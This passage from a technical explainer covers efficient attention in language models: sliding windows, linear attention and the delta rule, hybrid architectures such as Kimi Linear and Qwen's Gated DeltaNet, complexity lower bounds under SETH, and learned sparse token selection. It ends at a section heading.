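*Positional LSH* (2026) achieves near-linear growth in computation over a whole text, with a proven bound on the error, by hashing the positions of tokens instead of their content. It applies to models with ALiBi, a scheme that lowers each score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Nearby positions usually share a bucket, so the method computes dense attention within many short, randomly placed stretches of text. It can rely on position alone because ALiBi already gives distant tokens little weight, but a model that has to retrieve a fact from 100,000 tokens back needs to give those distant tokens substantial weight.

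## What do fixed patterns and fixed-size memories give up?

Hashing reduces the number of comparisons but takes time to find the right keys. Two other families of methods skip that search. With a fixed pattern, each token attends only to certain positions, such as the most recent thousand, regardless of their content. With a fixed-size memory, the model processes every token once and keeps only a summary that doesn't grow with the text. Both run fast on GPUs but lose information that dense attention would have kept.

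### Sliding windows

Sliding-window attention compares each query with only the w most recent keys, including its own token's, so a text of n tokens takes about n·w comparisons. With a window of 1,024, a million tokens need about a billion comparisons instead of 500 billion. The cache also stops growing, because the model can discard keys that have left the window. The 60-layer example model would need 252 MB per user at any length, instead of 246 GB at a million tokens.

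Information from outside the window can still arrive indirectly, through the layers. Suppose the window is three tokens wide and the model needs a fact from token 1 when it processes token 7. In the first layer, token 3 reads token 1. In the second, token 5 reads token 3, whose vector may now include the fact, and in the third, token 7 reads token 5. After l layers with windows of w tokens, the reach is about l·w tokens (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026, *Sliding-window beats linear attention*). Sixty layers with windows of 1,024 tokens reach back about 61,000 tokens, so a fact from 100,000 tokens back can't affect the next token unless the text has repeated it since.

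Facts can get lost within that reach too. Token 3 has to copy the fact before the model has processed the question at token 7, so its vector must carry anything a later token might need. If each hop passes on half the signal, an eighth of it survives three hops and about a thousandth survives ten. With dense attention, token 7 attends to token 1 directly.

Early designs added a few long-distance links. In the strided pattern of OpenAI's Sparse Transformer (2019), a token reads its nearest neighbors and every s-th token before it. With s = 4, token 16 reads tokens 13 to 16, plus 4, 8 and 12. It can't read token 6, but token 8 can, so a fact at token 6 can reach token 16 in two steps, though only if token 8 happened to copy it. If s is √n for a text of n tokens, two steps are enough for any distance, and the total is about 2n^1.5 comparisons, or two billion for a million tokens.

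Longformer (2020), from the Allen Institute for AI, combines a window with a few global tokens, such as the words of a question. Global tokens attend to the whole text, and every other token can attend to them. Google's BigBird (2020) adds some random links per token, which shorten the path between distant tokens. Global tokens work best in models that process a text in both directions, such as classifiers. In a model that generates text, the mask blocks attention to later tokens, so a global token at the start can't summarize the rest.

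### Attention sinks

Windows also fail in models trained with dense attention because they drop the first few tokens. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to put its weight somewhere. In these models, the first few tokens serve as this "attention sink". If the sink holds 80 percent of the weight when it drops out of the window, softmax spreads that weight over the remaining keys, making their weights five times larger, and the output degrades badly. Keeping the first four tokens readable at all times prevents this.

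Attention sinks don't preserve the content of the prompt. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) reports that a pure sliding window does poorly on long reasoning tasks because the model loses the opening tokens, which describe the problem and the available tools. OpenAI's gpt-oss models avoid this loss by alternating window layers with dense ones.

### Linear attention

A fixed-size memory takes in the whole text but doesn't keep the individual tokens. It relies on changing the order of multiplication in attention. Without softmax, attention would be (QKᵀ)V, which equals Q(KᵀV). Computing KᵀV first replaces the n-by-n grid of scores with a dₕ-by-dₕ grid, whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text.

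Softmax prevents this reordering, because it applies an exponential to every score in the large grid. Linear attention therefore replaces the exponential of q·k/√dₕ with φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a function that turns each vector into one with positive entries. Now the order is free again:

(φ(Q)φ(K)ᵀ)V = φ(Q)(φ(K)ᵀV)

If φ keeps the vectors at length dₕ, the left side takes 2n²dₕ multiplications and the right side takes 2ndₕ². For a million tokens and dₕ = 128, the left side takes about 7,800 times as many multiplications as the right, or 3,900 times as many if the dense program skips the masked half.

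Because of the mask, a token can't use a sum over all the keys, only over those up to its own position. The model therefore keeps two running totals, with each key and value written as a row:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)ᵀvₜ

zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)

The output is φ(qₜ)Sₜ divided by φ(qₜ)·zₜ, which makes the weights add up to one. Each new token takes the same amount of work, and the model needs no KV cache. The example model would store one 128-by-128 state for each of the 64 heads in each of its 60 layers. At 16 bits per number, these states would take 126 MB, as much as its KV cache takes for 512 tokens.

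### Why a fixed state has to overwrite something

Suppose keys have two entries, each value is a single number, φ changes nothing, and z is left out. A text mentions that Ana has locker 5 and Tom has locker 3. Ana's key is (1, 0) and Tom's is (0, 1), so the state is 5 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (5, 3). Ana's query, (1, 0), returns 5, which is correct.

Then the text adds that Eve has locker 10. In two dimensions, no third direction is at right angles to the other two, so Eve's key has to overlap with the others. If it is (0.6, 0.8), the state becomes (5, 3) + (6, 8) = (11, 11). Ana's and Tom's queries now both return 11, and Eve's returns 15.4, so all three answers are wrong. A KV cache would instead hold three separate entries. If Ana's query were (20, 0), the scores would be 20 for Ana, 12 for Eve and 0 for Tom, and softmax would give Ana 99.97 percent of the weight.

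A state with 128 rows has room for 128 keys at right angles to each other, while a long text has many thousands of tokens. Training can teach a model to store mainly what is likely to matter, but this selection happens before the model processes the question. Lufkin and colleagues argue that any fixed-size state eventually fills up, because new text keeps adding information.

### What Performer, Mamba and the delta rule change

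Google's Performer (2020) improves φ by using random projections chosen so that φ(q)·φ(k) equals the softmax exponential on average. The approximation gets better with more projections, but each one adds a row to the state.

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, comes from a different line of research on state-space models, but it also updates a state of fixed size. The current token determines how much of the old state the model keeps and how much new content it adds, so the model can learn to ignore filler and retain a name.

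With the delta rule, the model first reads what the state returns for the new key, then adds only the difference between that and the new value. In the locker example, the state (5, 3) returns 5.4 for Eve's key, which is 4.6 short of 10, so the new state is (5, 3) + 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7.76, 6.68). Eve's query now returns exactly 10. Ana's returns 7.76 and Tom's 6.68, which are still wrong but closer than with plain linear attention. The rule helps more when a fact changes. If Ana moves from locker 5 to locker 7 before Eve appears, plain linear attention adds the two numbers and returns 12, while the delta rule returns 7.

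Gated DeltaNet, the version in Alibaba's Qwen models, combines the delta rule with forgetting. Written with rows, the update in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) is

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜᵀ(vₜ − αₜkₜSₜ₋₁)

The model computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. A low α fades the whole state, and β sets how much of the difference to write. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, replaces the single α with a separate one for each entry of the key, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains. This lets some parts of the memory fade quickly while others last.

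### Windows compared with linear attention

Early results at scale were discouraging for linear attention. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten designs, including the linear-attention model Performer, over a wide range of sizes. The best design at one size was often not the best at another, and the standard transformer gained the most from scaling. This comparison is mostly of historical interest because it predates the gated delta rule.

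Training a new model is expensive, so many researchers have instead replaced the attention in an existing model with linear attention and trained it a little more. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues compared such conversions with a sliding window plus four sink tokens, which needs no training. On six mostly multiple-choice tests, a window of 64 tokens kept 99.0 percent of the original models' average score. The best conversion kept 99.1 percent, and most kept less.

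Tests that a 64-token window can pass reveal little about memory. The differences are much larger when the model has to write out a solution or use a long text. These are the scores, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and for QRWKV7, a linear conversion of it:

| Test | Dense | Window of 64 | Window of 512 | QRWKV7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math (GSM8K) | 75.6 | 0.0 | 41.7 | 29.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 64.0 | 12.8 | 39.6 | 45.1 |
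| Long documents (LongBench) | 36.5 | 12.8 | 17.2 | 10.5 |
| Retrieval and counting (part of RULER) | 98.6 | 4.0 | 22.7 | 10.9 |
| Facts hidden in 16,000 tokens (BABILong) | 61.0 | 32.7 | 44.2 | 45.2 |

The larger window does better in three of the five rows, but neither method comes close to dense attention. The researchers also hid a single fact in texts of about 4,000 tokens and tested Llama-3.1-8B. With a window of 512 tokens, the model found the fact 19 to 23 percent of the time, compared with nearly 100 percent for dense attention. The window covers an eighth of such a text, so 12.5 percent of randomly placed facts would already lie inside it. Passing information through the layers seems to have added little.

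Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues recommend windows with sinks for anyone who needs a small, fixed memory and has little money for training. That follows from their results, but they didn't test models trained with linear attention from the start, or hybrids, which mix sub-quadratic layers with some dense ones.

### Kimi Linear and MiniMax's return to dense attention

Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) report in *Kimi Linear* the first hybrid of linear and full attention to outperform full attention alone in fair comparisons, on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. Their model repeats three layers of linear attention (Kimi Delta Attention) followed by one layer of full attention. They found that linear attention alone still struggled with exact copying and precise retrieval, and that this 3:1 ratio best balanced quality and speed.

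The ratio makes the KV cache up to four times smaller. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* model card reports a speedup of 3.98 times at 128,000 tokens, and 6.3 times for each output token at a million. At 4,000 tokens, the speed is about the same as with full attention. The speedup can exceed four times because a smaller cache also leaves room for more users in a batch, as *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* points out.

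The same month, the Chinese company MiniMax moved in the opposite direction. Its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, combined dense layers with lightning attention, a form of linear attention, but its new model, M2, used dense attention in all 62 layers. MiniMax (2025) gave its reasons in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The hybrid had looked as good as dense attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it did clearly worse on reasoning that combines several facts. MiniMax developed tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match dense attention, but couldn't tell whether those tests would still predict real performance in a larger model.

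The software was a problem too. MiniMax found that linear attention was more sensitive to rounding, and that many versions were limited by memory traffic even in training. Serving systems also save money by reusing the cache for a prompt's opening when many requests share it. They can cut a KV cache off at any token, but a running state mixes the tokens together, so the system has to save copies of the state at the points where it may be reused. MiniMax considered these problems solvable. It wrote that, in theory, linear attention starts to need less computation than dense attention at a few thousand tokens.

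MiniMax also tried converting M2 into a hybrid with sliding windows. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company continued training on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, trying different ratios and sink tokens, but every version got worse at retrieval and multi-step reasoning. MiniMax attributes this to the heads that retrieve distant information, which form early in training and hardly change afterward.

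Alibaba's Qwen team got better results by training hybrids from the start. It compared three models with 25 billion parameters, trained on 480 billion tokens. One used dense attention throughout, and the two hybrids kept it in one layer out of four. Averaged over nine tests, the dense model scored 49.9, the hybrid with 128-token windows scored 51.2, and the hybrid with Gated DeltaNet scored 53.8. None of the tests measures retrieval from long texts, so the comparison doesn't address MiniMax's main objection.

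The different starting points may explain why the window hybrids turned out so differently, but they can't explain the weakness of MiniMax-Text-01, which was a hybrid from the beginning. That weakness may come from its lightning attention, which fades old information at a fixed rate and has no delta rule, or from having only one dense layer in eight. Hybrids may also face a more fundamental limit, since *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that some need a memory that grows at least as fast as √n to chain facts together. MiniMax has since moved to sparse attention, in which each query reads a selection of the earlier tokens.

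### What open models use in late 2026

Hybrids are now common among the largest open models. Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that Alibaba has used Gated DeltaNet hybrids from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8. The Flash-Next model is an early preview of the Qwen4 design. The table uses figures for these and other models from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. A KiB is 1,024 bytes.

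| Model (2026) | Layers with a fixed-size state | Other attention layers | Cache growth per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June) | 48 Mamba-2 | 12 dense | 12 KiB |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 dense | 27 KiB |
| Qwen3.8-27B (August) | 48 Gated DeltaNet | 16 dense | 64 KiB |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (August) | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 sparse | 24 KiB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 sparse | 33 KiB |

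Other developers use windows for the sub-quadratic layers. Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab, has 55 window layers and 11 dense ones. DeepSeek, Mistral and Tencent rely mainly on sparse or compressed attention instead. None of the models Raschka lists from the second half of 2026 uses windows or fixed-size states alone.

The two newest hybrids in the table have also replaced their dense layers with sparse ones. In K3.1 Pro, each query in those 24 layers attends to at most 2,048 earlier tokens, which a small scoring module selects. The cache still holds every token, and it grows slightly faster than K3's, probably because the scoring module stores its own key.

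### Why hybrids are still quadratic, and why developers use them

A hybrid's attention compute still grows with n² because some of its layers remain dense. If 45 of the example model's 60 layers switch to linear attention, the other 15 use 246 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs for a prompt of a million tokens, down from 983 × 10¹⁵ when all 60 were dense. At two million tokens, those 15 layers also use 983 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, so the hybrid only doubles the prompt length that a given amount of attention compute can handle.

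With the weights included and the linear layers' small contribution ignored, the total falls by a factor of about 1.6 for a 100,000-token prompt, 3.1 for a million tokens, and 3.9 for ten million. The factor can't exceed four, because a quarter of the layers are still dense.

Shrinking the cache by a factor of three or four is useful at the context lengths companies offer. K3 accepts up to about a million tokens, and its cache at that length takes 28 GB. If all 93 of its attention layers were dense, instead of only 24, the cache would take 107 GB, more than one H100 can hold.

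The dense layers also make up for the main weakness of a fixed state. In the locker example, one dense layer could look up Ana's number directly, even after the state had mixed it with Eve's. The linear layers can then keep track of the general content, for which approximate memory is often enough. The Qwen team found the periodic dense layers particularly important for long texts. Removing them would make the model truly linear, but nobody has shown that such a model's memory would be good enough at the sizes of today's leading models.

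## Can a fast algorithm approximate attention on every input?

Every method so far loses accuracy on some texts. Better engineering might recover some of that accuracy, but theorists have tried to find out how much of the loss is unavoidable. They ask whether any algorithm, including those not yet invented, could quickly approximate attention for every possible set of queries, keys and values. Probably none can, although the main assumption behind this conclusion was disproved in October 2026.

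In this literature, an algorithm is "truly" sub-quadratic if its running time grows at most as n^(2−q) for some fixed q above zero, so a running time of n²/log n doesn't qualify.

### Why large scores make attention hard

*Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) shows that whether a fast algorithm can approximate attention on every input depends on how large the entries of the queries and keys can get. Let B be the largest absolute value of any entry in Q, K and V, and let the head dimension dₕ grow in proportion to log n. If B grows more slowly than √(log n), Alman and Song's algorithm approximates attention in n^(1+o(1)) time, which is almost linear, with error that shrinks as a power of n. If B is a large enough multiple of √(log n), no truly sub-quadratic algorithm can be that accurate on every input, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which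 is a conjecture.

The threshold is roughly the point at which attention can single out one token. Alman and Song divide dot products by dₕ instead of √dₕ, so all scores lie between −B² and B², and one key's exponential can be at most e^(2B²) times another's. With B = 1 that ratio is 7.4, so in a text of a million tokens no key can get more than 0.00074 percent of the weight. To get half the weight against a million keys with equal scores, a key has to score about 13.8 higher, which is the natural log of a million. Scores can differ by log n only if B² is at least half of log n. The fast algorithm works for heads that average over the whole text, but not for heads that look up a particular fact.

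The algorithm replaces the exponential with a polynomial, such as 1 + x + x²/2. A power of a dot product expands into products of entries, so the program can list these products for each query and each key as vectors φ(q) and φ(k). The dot product φ(q)·φ(k) then gives the approximate exponential, as in linear attention. This polynomial gives 2.5 instead of 2.72 at x = 1, which may be good enough, but 110 instead of about a million at x = 13.8. Larger scores need higher powers, which make the lists much longer. For vectors with 128 entries, powers up to two give 8,385 products, and powers up to four give about 12 million, far more than the million key comparisons per query that the algorithm is meant to avoid.

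Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues (2026), in *Support Basis*, show that real models rarely keep their entries as small as the algorithm requires.

### Turning a search problem into attention

The proof of the lower bound shows that a fast attention algorithm would also solve a search problem that seems hard. Given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, the task is to find a pair, one vector from each list, that differ in close to the fewest positions. Checking every pair takes n² comparisons.

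Alman and Song use the first list as queries and the second as keys. They first extend each vector with its complement, so that half of its entries are ones. The fewer positions two vectors differ in, the larger their dot product, so the closest pair gets the highest score. They then scale up the vectors until a small difference in distance becomes a large difference in attention weight, which requires entries of about √(log n).

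Attention outputs only weighted averages of the values, however, not the scores themselves. Alman and Song therefore add dummy keys with a known score, and set the values to 1 for real keys and 0 for dummies. The output for a query is then the share of its weight on the real keys. In their construction the dummies score higher than the real keys, so this share is tiny, and detecting a close pair from it requires an extremely accurate approximation. Their theorem left open whether a fast algorithm could guarantee a rougher one.

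In *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*, Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) closed that gap by giving the dummies a score between those of close and distant pairs. Suppose there are a million keys, distant pairs score at most 0, a close pair scores 40, and a single dummy scores 20. The real keys then hold at most 0.2 percent of a query's weight if it has no close partner, and almost all of it if it has one. An algorithm with any error below one half can distinguish these cases. An error of one half is no use, because a program can achieve it by always answering 0.5. So under SETH, a truly sub-quadratic algorithm can't guarantee anything useful on all inputs once B reaches a large enough multiple of √(log n).

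Haverbeck and colleagues also let the program take any polynomial amount of time to organize the KV cache before the query arrives. Even then, it can't answer every query with useful accuracy in n^(1−q) time. It also can't always find, in that time, a small set of keys that holds a given share of the weight, even if a single key is guaranteed to hold that much. This result applies to hash tables, indexers and search trees of any design that are meant to work on every input.

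### SETH is false, but the bound may survive

SETH is a conjecture about satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "x or y or not z", that must all hold. With m variables, trying every combination takes 2^m steps. Known algorithms are faster when each clause has at most k variables, but their advantage shrinks as k grows. According to SETH, it must shrink to nothing, meaning that for every ε above zero, there is some k for which no algorithm runs in 2^((1−ε)m) time.

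The reduction from a formula to a problem about pairs of vectors splits the formula's m variables into two halves and lists all 2^(m/2) ways to set each half. It turns each setting into a vector with a 1 for every clause that the setting leaves unsatisfied. The formula has a solution exactly when a vector from one list is orthogonal to a vector from the other, meaning that the two never have a 1 in the same position. With 60 variables, each list has 2^30 vectors, or about a billion. An algorithm that finds an orthogonal pair among n vectors in n^1.9 steps would solve the formula in 2^57 steps instead of 2^60. In 2018, Aviad Rubinstein extended the argument to finding approximately closest pairs, and both attention papers build on that result.

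In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently announced algorithms that refute SETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives their running time as 2^O(m log log m / √(log m)) for any fixed k. The exponent grows more slowly than m, so for any ε less than 1 it is below (1−ε)m when m is large enough. The attention theorems, as originally stated, therefore rest on a false assumption.

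The new satisfiability algorithms don't give us a fast algorithm for attention, because the reduction shows how to solve satisfiability using attention, not the reverse. They are also far from practical use. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this kind gain nothing on general formulas with three variables per clause until there are about 2^6000 variables.

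The attention bounds can instead rest on a weaker conjecture, that finding an orthogonal pair takes close to n² steps. SETH implies this orthogonal vectors conjecture, but the conjecture could be true even if SETH is false. It is enough for the basic attention bound because Lijie Chen and Ryan Williams proved in 2019 that a truly sub-quadratic algorithm for the orthogonal-pair problem would give one for the approximate-closest-pair problem, and vice versa. The conjecture was still open in November 2026, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026), and the new satisfiability algorithms aren't known to break it. For vectors of length c·log n, the best known algorithm takes n^(2−1/O(log c)) steps, so its exponent approaches 2 as c grows. Chukhin also proves a version of the conjecture for slightly longer vectors without assumptions, but only for circuits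 with a fixed number of layers of "and" and "or" gates.

Brunner and colleagues propose basing other lower bounds on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out only algorithms that run in 2^(L^(1−ε)) time, where L is the length of the formula. This hypothesis supports many results about exponentially hard problems, but not the attention bound, since solving a 60-variable formula in 2^57 steps wouldn't contradict it. They also note that a version of SETH with clauses of unlimited length is still open. That version would imply that orthogonal pairs are hard to find, but only among vectors longer than those in the attention theorems.

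The orthogonal vectors conjecture could also turn out to be false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the similar 3SUM conjecture in October, and *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) followed in November. But a refutation might make little practical difference. The first algorithm to refute the 3SUM conjecture takes n^1.9992 steps instead of n². The same improvement in attention would save about 1 percent of the steps at a million tokens, before any overhead.

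The theorems also describe how running time grows with n, and they assume that the head dimension grows too. A real head might have 128 dimensions at every length, which is about nine times log n at a million tokens. The theorems therefore prove nothing about a particular model at a particular length, but they explain why nobody has found a method that is both fast and accurate on every input.

### Tasks that need quadratic time or a growing memory

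Some models, such as Mamba, replace attention with a different computation. To cover these models too, Josh Alman and Hantao Yu (2025) studied a task instead of the attention formula in *Fundamental limitations on subquadratic alternatives to transformers*. The task is to find, among many documents, a pair whose similarity is close to the highest of any pair. They proved that a transformer can do this and that, again assuming a conjecture of this type, no truly sub-quadratic algorithm can. The limit applies to any model whose total running time is truly sub-quadratic, whether it uses linear attention, Mamba layers or hashing. It doesn't apply to hybrids that keep some dense attention layers, because their running time is still quadratic.

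If each vector marks which words a document contains, finding two documents with no words in common is the orthogonal vectors problem. The limit on sub-quadratic algorithms for this task holds as long as the orthogonal vectors conjecture is true. Few prompts require comparing every pair of documents, though searching a large set of contracts for two that contradict each other comes close.

The limits on copying can be proved by counting, without a conjecture. A memory of b bits can be in 2^b states, and there are D^n possible texts of n tokens from a vocabulary of D. A model that has to repeat any text exactly from memory needs a different state for each text, so b must be at least n·log₂D. Samy Jelassi and colleagues proved a bound of this kind in *Repeat After Me* (2024), and also showed that a two-layer transformer can copy texts exponentially longer than its size. Simran Arora and colleagues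 proved a similar limit on recall in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024). If a model reads a list of names and numbers before it learns which name the question is about, it has to remember the whole list, so its memory must grow in proportion to the list.

These bounds apply to sliding windows, linear attention and Mamba, but not to methods that keep the whole cache and read only part of it. They are also quite loose. The 60-layer example model with linear attention had a state of 126 MB, or about a billion bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries 17 bits, so the state has enough bits for 59 million tokens. Real linear models fail at recall with far fewer tokens because their keys start to overlap.

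### Why ordinary text is easier

The hard inputs in these proofs are artificial, and a method can avoid the lower bounds by assuming easier inputs. HyperAttention, the hashing method that pairs up sorted blocks, does this. Its near-linear running time depends on two assumptions about the grid of attention weights, according to *Conv-Basis* (2024). The first is that the columns have similar norms, meaning that no key receives far more attention than the others across many queries. The second is that the grid contains few large entries, because the method spends time on each one. An attention sink breaks the first assumption, so a program has to handle it separately.

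Lufkin and colleagues at the AI company Zyphra measured how concentrated attention is in real text. They ran Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on six fiction books and found, for each query, the smallest set of keys that held a share p of the attention weight. At every p below 1 that they tested, the average size of this set grew as a power of the context length with an exponent below one. If the exponent were 0.7, for example, a text ten times as long would need only five times as many keys, so the fraction of keys needed would halve. A text of random tokens and equally random questions would not show this pattern, and they accept that it would need full quadratic attention.

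The pattern was less clear in Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B, whose attention layers have no positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position. The missing encoding may be the reason, but the two models also differ in other ways. The sample was also narrow, with only six novels, and attention may be spread differently in code and tool output. A small set of important keys speeds up attention only if the program can find it without scoring every key.

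A model can therefore ignore most of a novel for any single query. Lufkin and colleagues also tested whether it could delete the ignored keys. In a text of 261,548 tokens, they combined the sets of keys used by more and more of the recent queries, and the union grew until it included nearly the whole cache. If each query picked 1 percent of the keys at random, 100 queries would use 63 percent of them and 500 queries would use 99 percent. Real queries overlap more than random ones, so their union grows more slowly.

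A key that gets little weight from one query may therefore matter to a later one. Skipping the key for the current query reduces the reading per token, but deleting it could remove information that matters later. If sparse attention only skips keys, the stored cache still grows in proportion to n. Not every key in these sets is essential, since at a high p a set includes many keys with very little weight. Some keys could be deleted without harm, but the program can't identify them in advance.

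### How much skipping keys can change the output

Suppose the skipped keys hold a share ε of the weight, and let V be the length of the longest value vector. The full output is a mixture of two averages:

full output = (1 − ε) × average of kept values + ε × average of skipped values

After skipping, the program rescales the remaining weights to add up to one, so it outputs the average of the kept values. The difference is

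ε × (average of kept values − average of skipped values)

The weighted averages of the kept and skipped values can't be longer than V, the length of the longest value, so skipping a fraction ε of the attention weight shifts the output by at most 2εV. In "Ana lent Tom her", skipping "lent" and "her" removes 16.5 percent of the weight, and the longest value has length 10. The bound is therefore 3.3, but the output moves only 1.3, from (6.1, 2.2) to (7.3, 2.7). The shift reaches the bound only when all the kept values point one way, all the skipped values point the opposite way, and every value has length V.

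Keeping 95 percent of the weight limits the shift to a tenth of V, while keeping 75 percent allows up to half of V, which could be serious. Lufkin and colleagues argue that much of the skipped weight is noise, because softmax can't give an irrelevant token a weight of exactly zero. The bound covers only one head in one layer. Later layers can amplify or dampen the error, so the bound doesn't translate directly into a loss of accuracy on a task.

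Its other weakness is that it compares the shift with the longest value rather than with the output itself. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Is Matrix Approximation, Not Choosing from a Bag of Values*, built an example in which this matters a lot. It has two queries and two keys:

| | Weight from query 1 | Weight from query 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | (0, 0.1) |
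| Key 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | (100, 200) |

Key 1 has 66 times as much total weight as key 2, so almost any sparse method would keep it, but nearly all of the output comes from key 2. For query 1, the full output is (1, 2.1), and key 1 contributes only (0, 0.1). Across both queries, keeping only key 1 gives an error of 98 percent, while keeping only key 2 gives 3 percent. Keeping only key 1 shifts the output for query 1 by 2.2, which is within the bound of 4.5, but the full output has a length of only 2.3.

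Wan and colleagues calculate these errors without rescaling the weights. With rescaling, key 2 would get a weight of one and the output would be (100, 200) for both queries, about 96 times as long as the full output for query 1 and 49 times as long as the full output for query 2. Neither key alone would then be enough. The program would have to use key 2 with its small weight, which requires a rough estimate of how much weight it skipped.

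Their method, MASA, ranks keys by how much each one reduces the squared error of the output. For a query with full output o, a key with weight a and value v scores

2a(o·v) − a²|v|²

For query 1, key 1 scores 0.4 and key 2 scores 5.4, so MASA keeps key 2. The formula requires the full output, which sparse methods are designed to avoid computing, so MASA estimates that output from the coarse, block-level scores that existing methods already use to choose keys. Wan and colleagues added MASA to three such methods and report consistent gains in accuracy.

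The example depends on one value being more than 2,000 times as long as the other. Wan and colleagues found that unusually long values can dominate the score in real models, so they shorten long values or rescale all of them before ranking. If MASA reduced both values to length one, one of the settings they describe, it would choose key 1, as ranking by weight does.

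## How do current models choose which tokens to read?

Large deployed models with sparse attention mostly use learned selection. The whole cache stays in memory. For each new query, a small trained module called the indexer gives the earlier tokens a rough score, and the model computes exact attention over the few that score highest. The Reformer used random buckets for a similar purpose, but developers can train an indexer to find the keys that dense attention would weight most heavily.

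### Selecting blocks of tokens

Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA), which Enzhe Lu and colleagues at Moonshot AI introduced in 2025, cuts the text into large blocks and averages the keys in each one. For each query, the model scores every block by taking the dot product of the query and the block's average key, then applies ordinary attention within the highest-scoring blocks. With 512-token blocks, a million-token text requires about 2,000 block scores per query.

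Averaging the scores in a block can hide a single important key. If one key in a block of 512 scores 10 and the others score 0, the block averages 0.02 and ranks below a block of irrelevant keys that each score 0.1. In a block of 64, the same key would raise the average to 0.16, and the block would rank higher. Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention*, similarly found with a statistical model that MoBA depends on telling relevant blocks from irrelevant ones, and that smaller blocks make this easier. Small blocks run inefficiently on GPUs, so the researchers also had to write a faster program for them.

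Blocks suit GPUs because GPUs fetch memory fastest in long, unbroken stretches. In *LongCat Sparse Attention*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much bandwidth is lost by fetching tokens one by one on the accelerators used by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. Each core can wait for about 50 pieces of memory at once, each 512 bytes long. A token's cached vector is 1,152 bytes, so it takes up three pieces and fills three quarters of their space. Fetching one token at a time therefore uses 3/50 × 3/4, or 4.5 percent, of the core's peak memory bandwidth. If the selected tokens are adjacent, the core can request many of them together.

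DeepSeek's first design for learned selection was Native Sparse Attention (NSA), which Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, built from three branches:

- The compression branch uses a small network to turn 32 neighboring tokens into one key and one value, and starts a new group every 16 tokens. Each query attends to all of these compressed entries, which gives it a rough view of the whole text.
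- The selection branch reads 16 blocks of 64 tokens in full. It picks them using the attention weights from the compression branch, so it needs hardly any extra scoring. The first block and the two most recent ones always count among the 16.
- The window branch reads the last 512 tokens.

The model computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each branch and adds up the weighted outputs. Each branch has its own keys and values because, Yuan and colleagues explain, the model could otherwise learn to rely on nearby tokens and neglect the other two branches. Heads that share a key-value head also share their selected blocks. If 16 such heads each selected different blocks, the program would have to read up to 16 times as much of the cache.

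In a context of n tokens, each NSA query reads up to n/16 compressed entries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent tokens. At 65,536 tokens, the total is up to 5,632, so dense attention reads 11.6 times as much. The ratio rises to 15.6 at a million tokens but can't exceed 16, because the compression branch covers the whole text with about one entry per 16 tokens.

MiniMax went back to dense attention for its M2 model but uses block selection in MiniMax-M3. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu et al., 2026) describes an indexer with one short key per token and one short query for each group of heads. The indexer scores every earlier token, gives each block of 128 tokens the score of its highest-scoring key, and selects 16 blocks, or 2,048 tokens, always including the block that contains the query. Using the highest score prevents important keys from getting lost in an average, but the indexer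 has to score every token to find it.

Lai and colleagues' test model has 64 query heads in four groups. For each pair of tokens, dense attention computes 64 scores and adds 64 weighted values, while the indexer computes only four scores. If the indexer's vectors have 128 entries, like the main ones, it does 1/32 of the arithmetic of dense attention. The reported totals fit this assumption. Beyond about 131,000 tokens, the indexer does more arithmetic than the attention over the tokens it selects. At a million tokens, total attention arithmetic is 28.4 times lower than with dense attention, and the indexer does almost nine tenths of what remains.

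Blocks also help in prefill, where many queries select the same block. A program that handles one query at a time does about 16 FLOPs for each byte it loads. Lai and colleagues instead load each block once and gather all the queries that selected it, which raises the ratio to about 85 FLOPs per byte. Nearly every query selects the first block of the text, probably because it contains the attention sink, so the program splits that block's queries among many processors.

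### DeepSeek Sparse Attention, step by step

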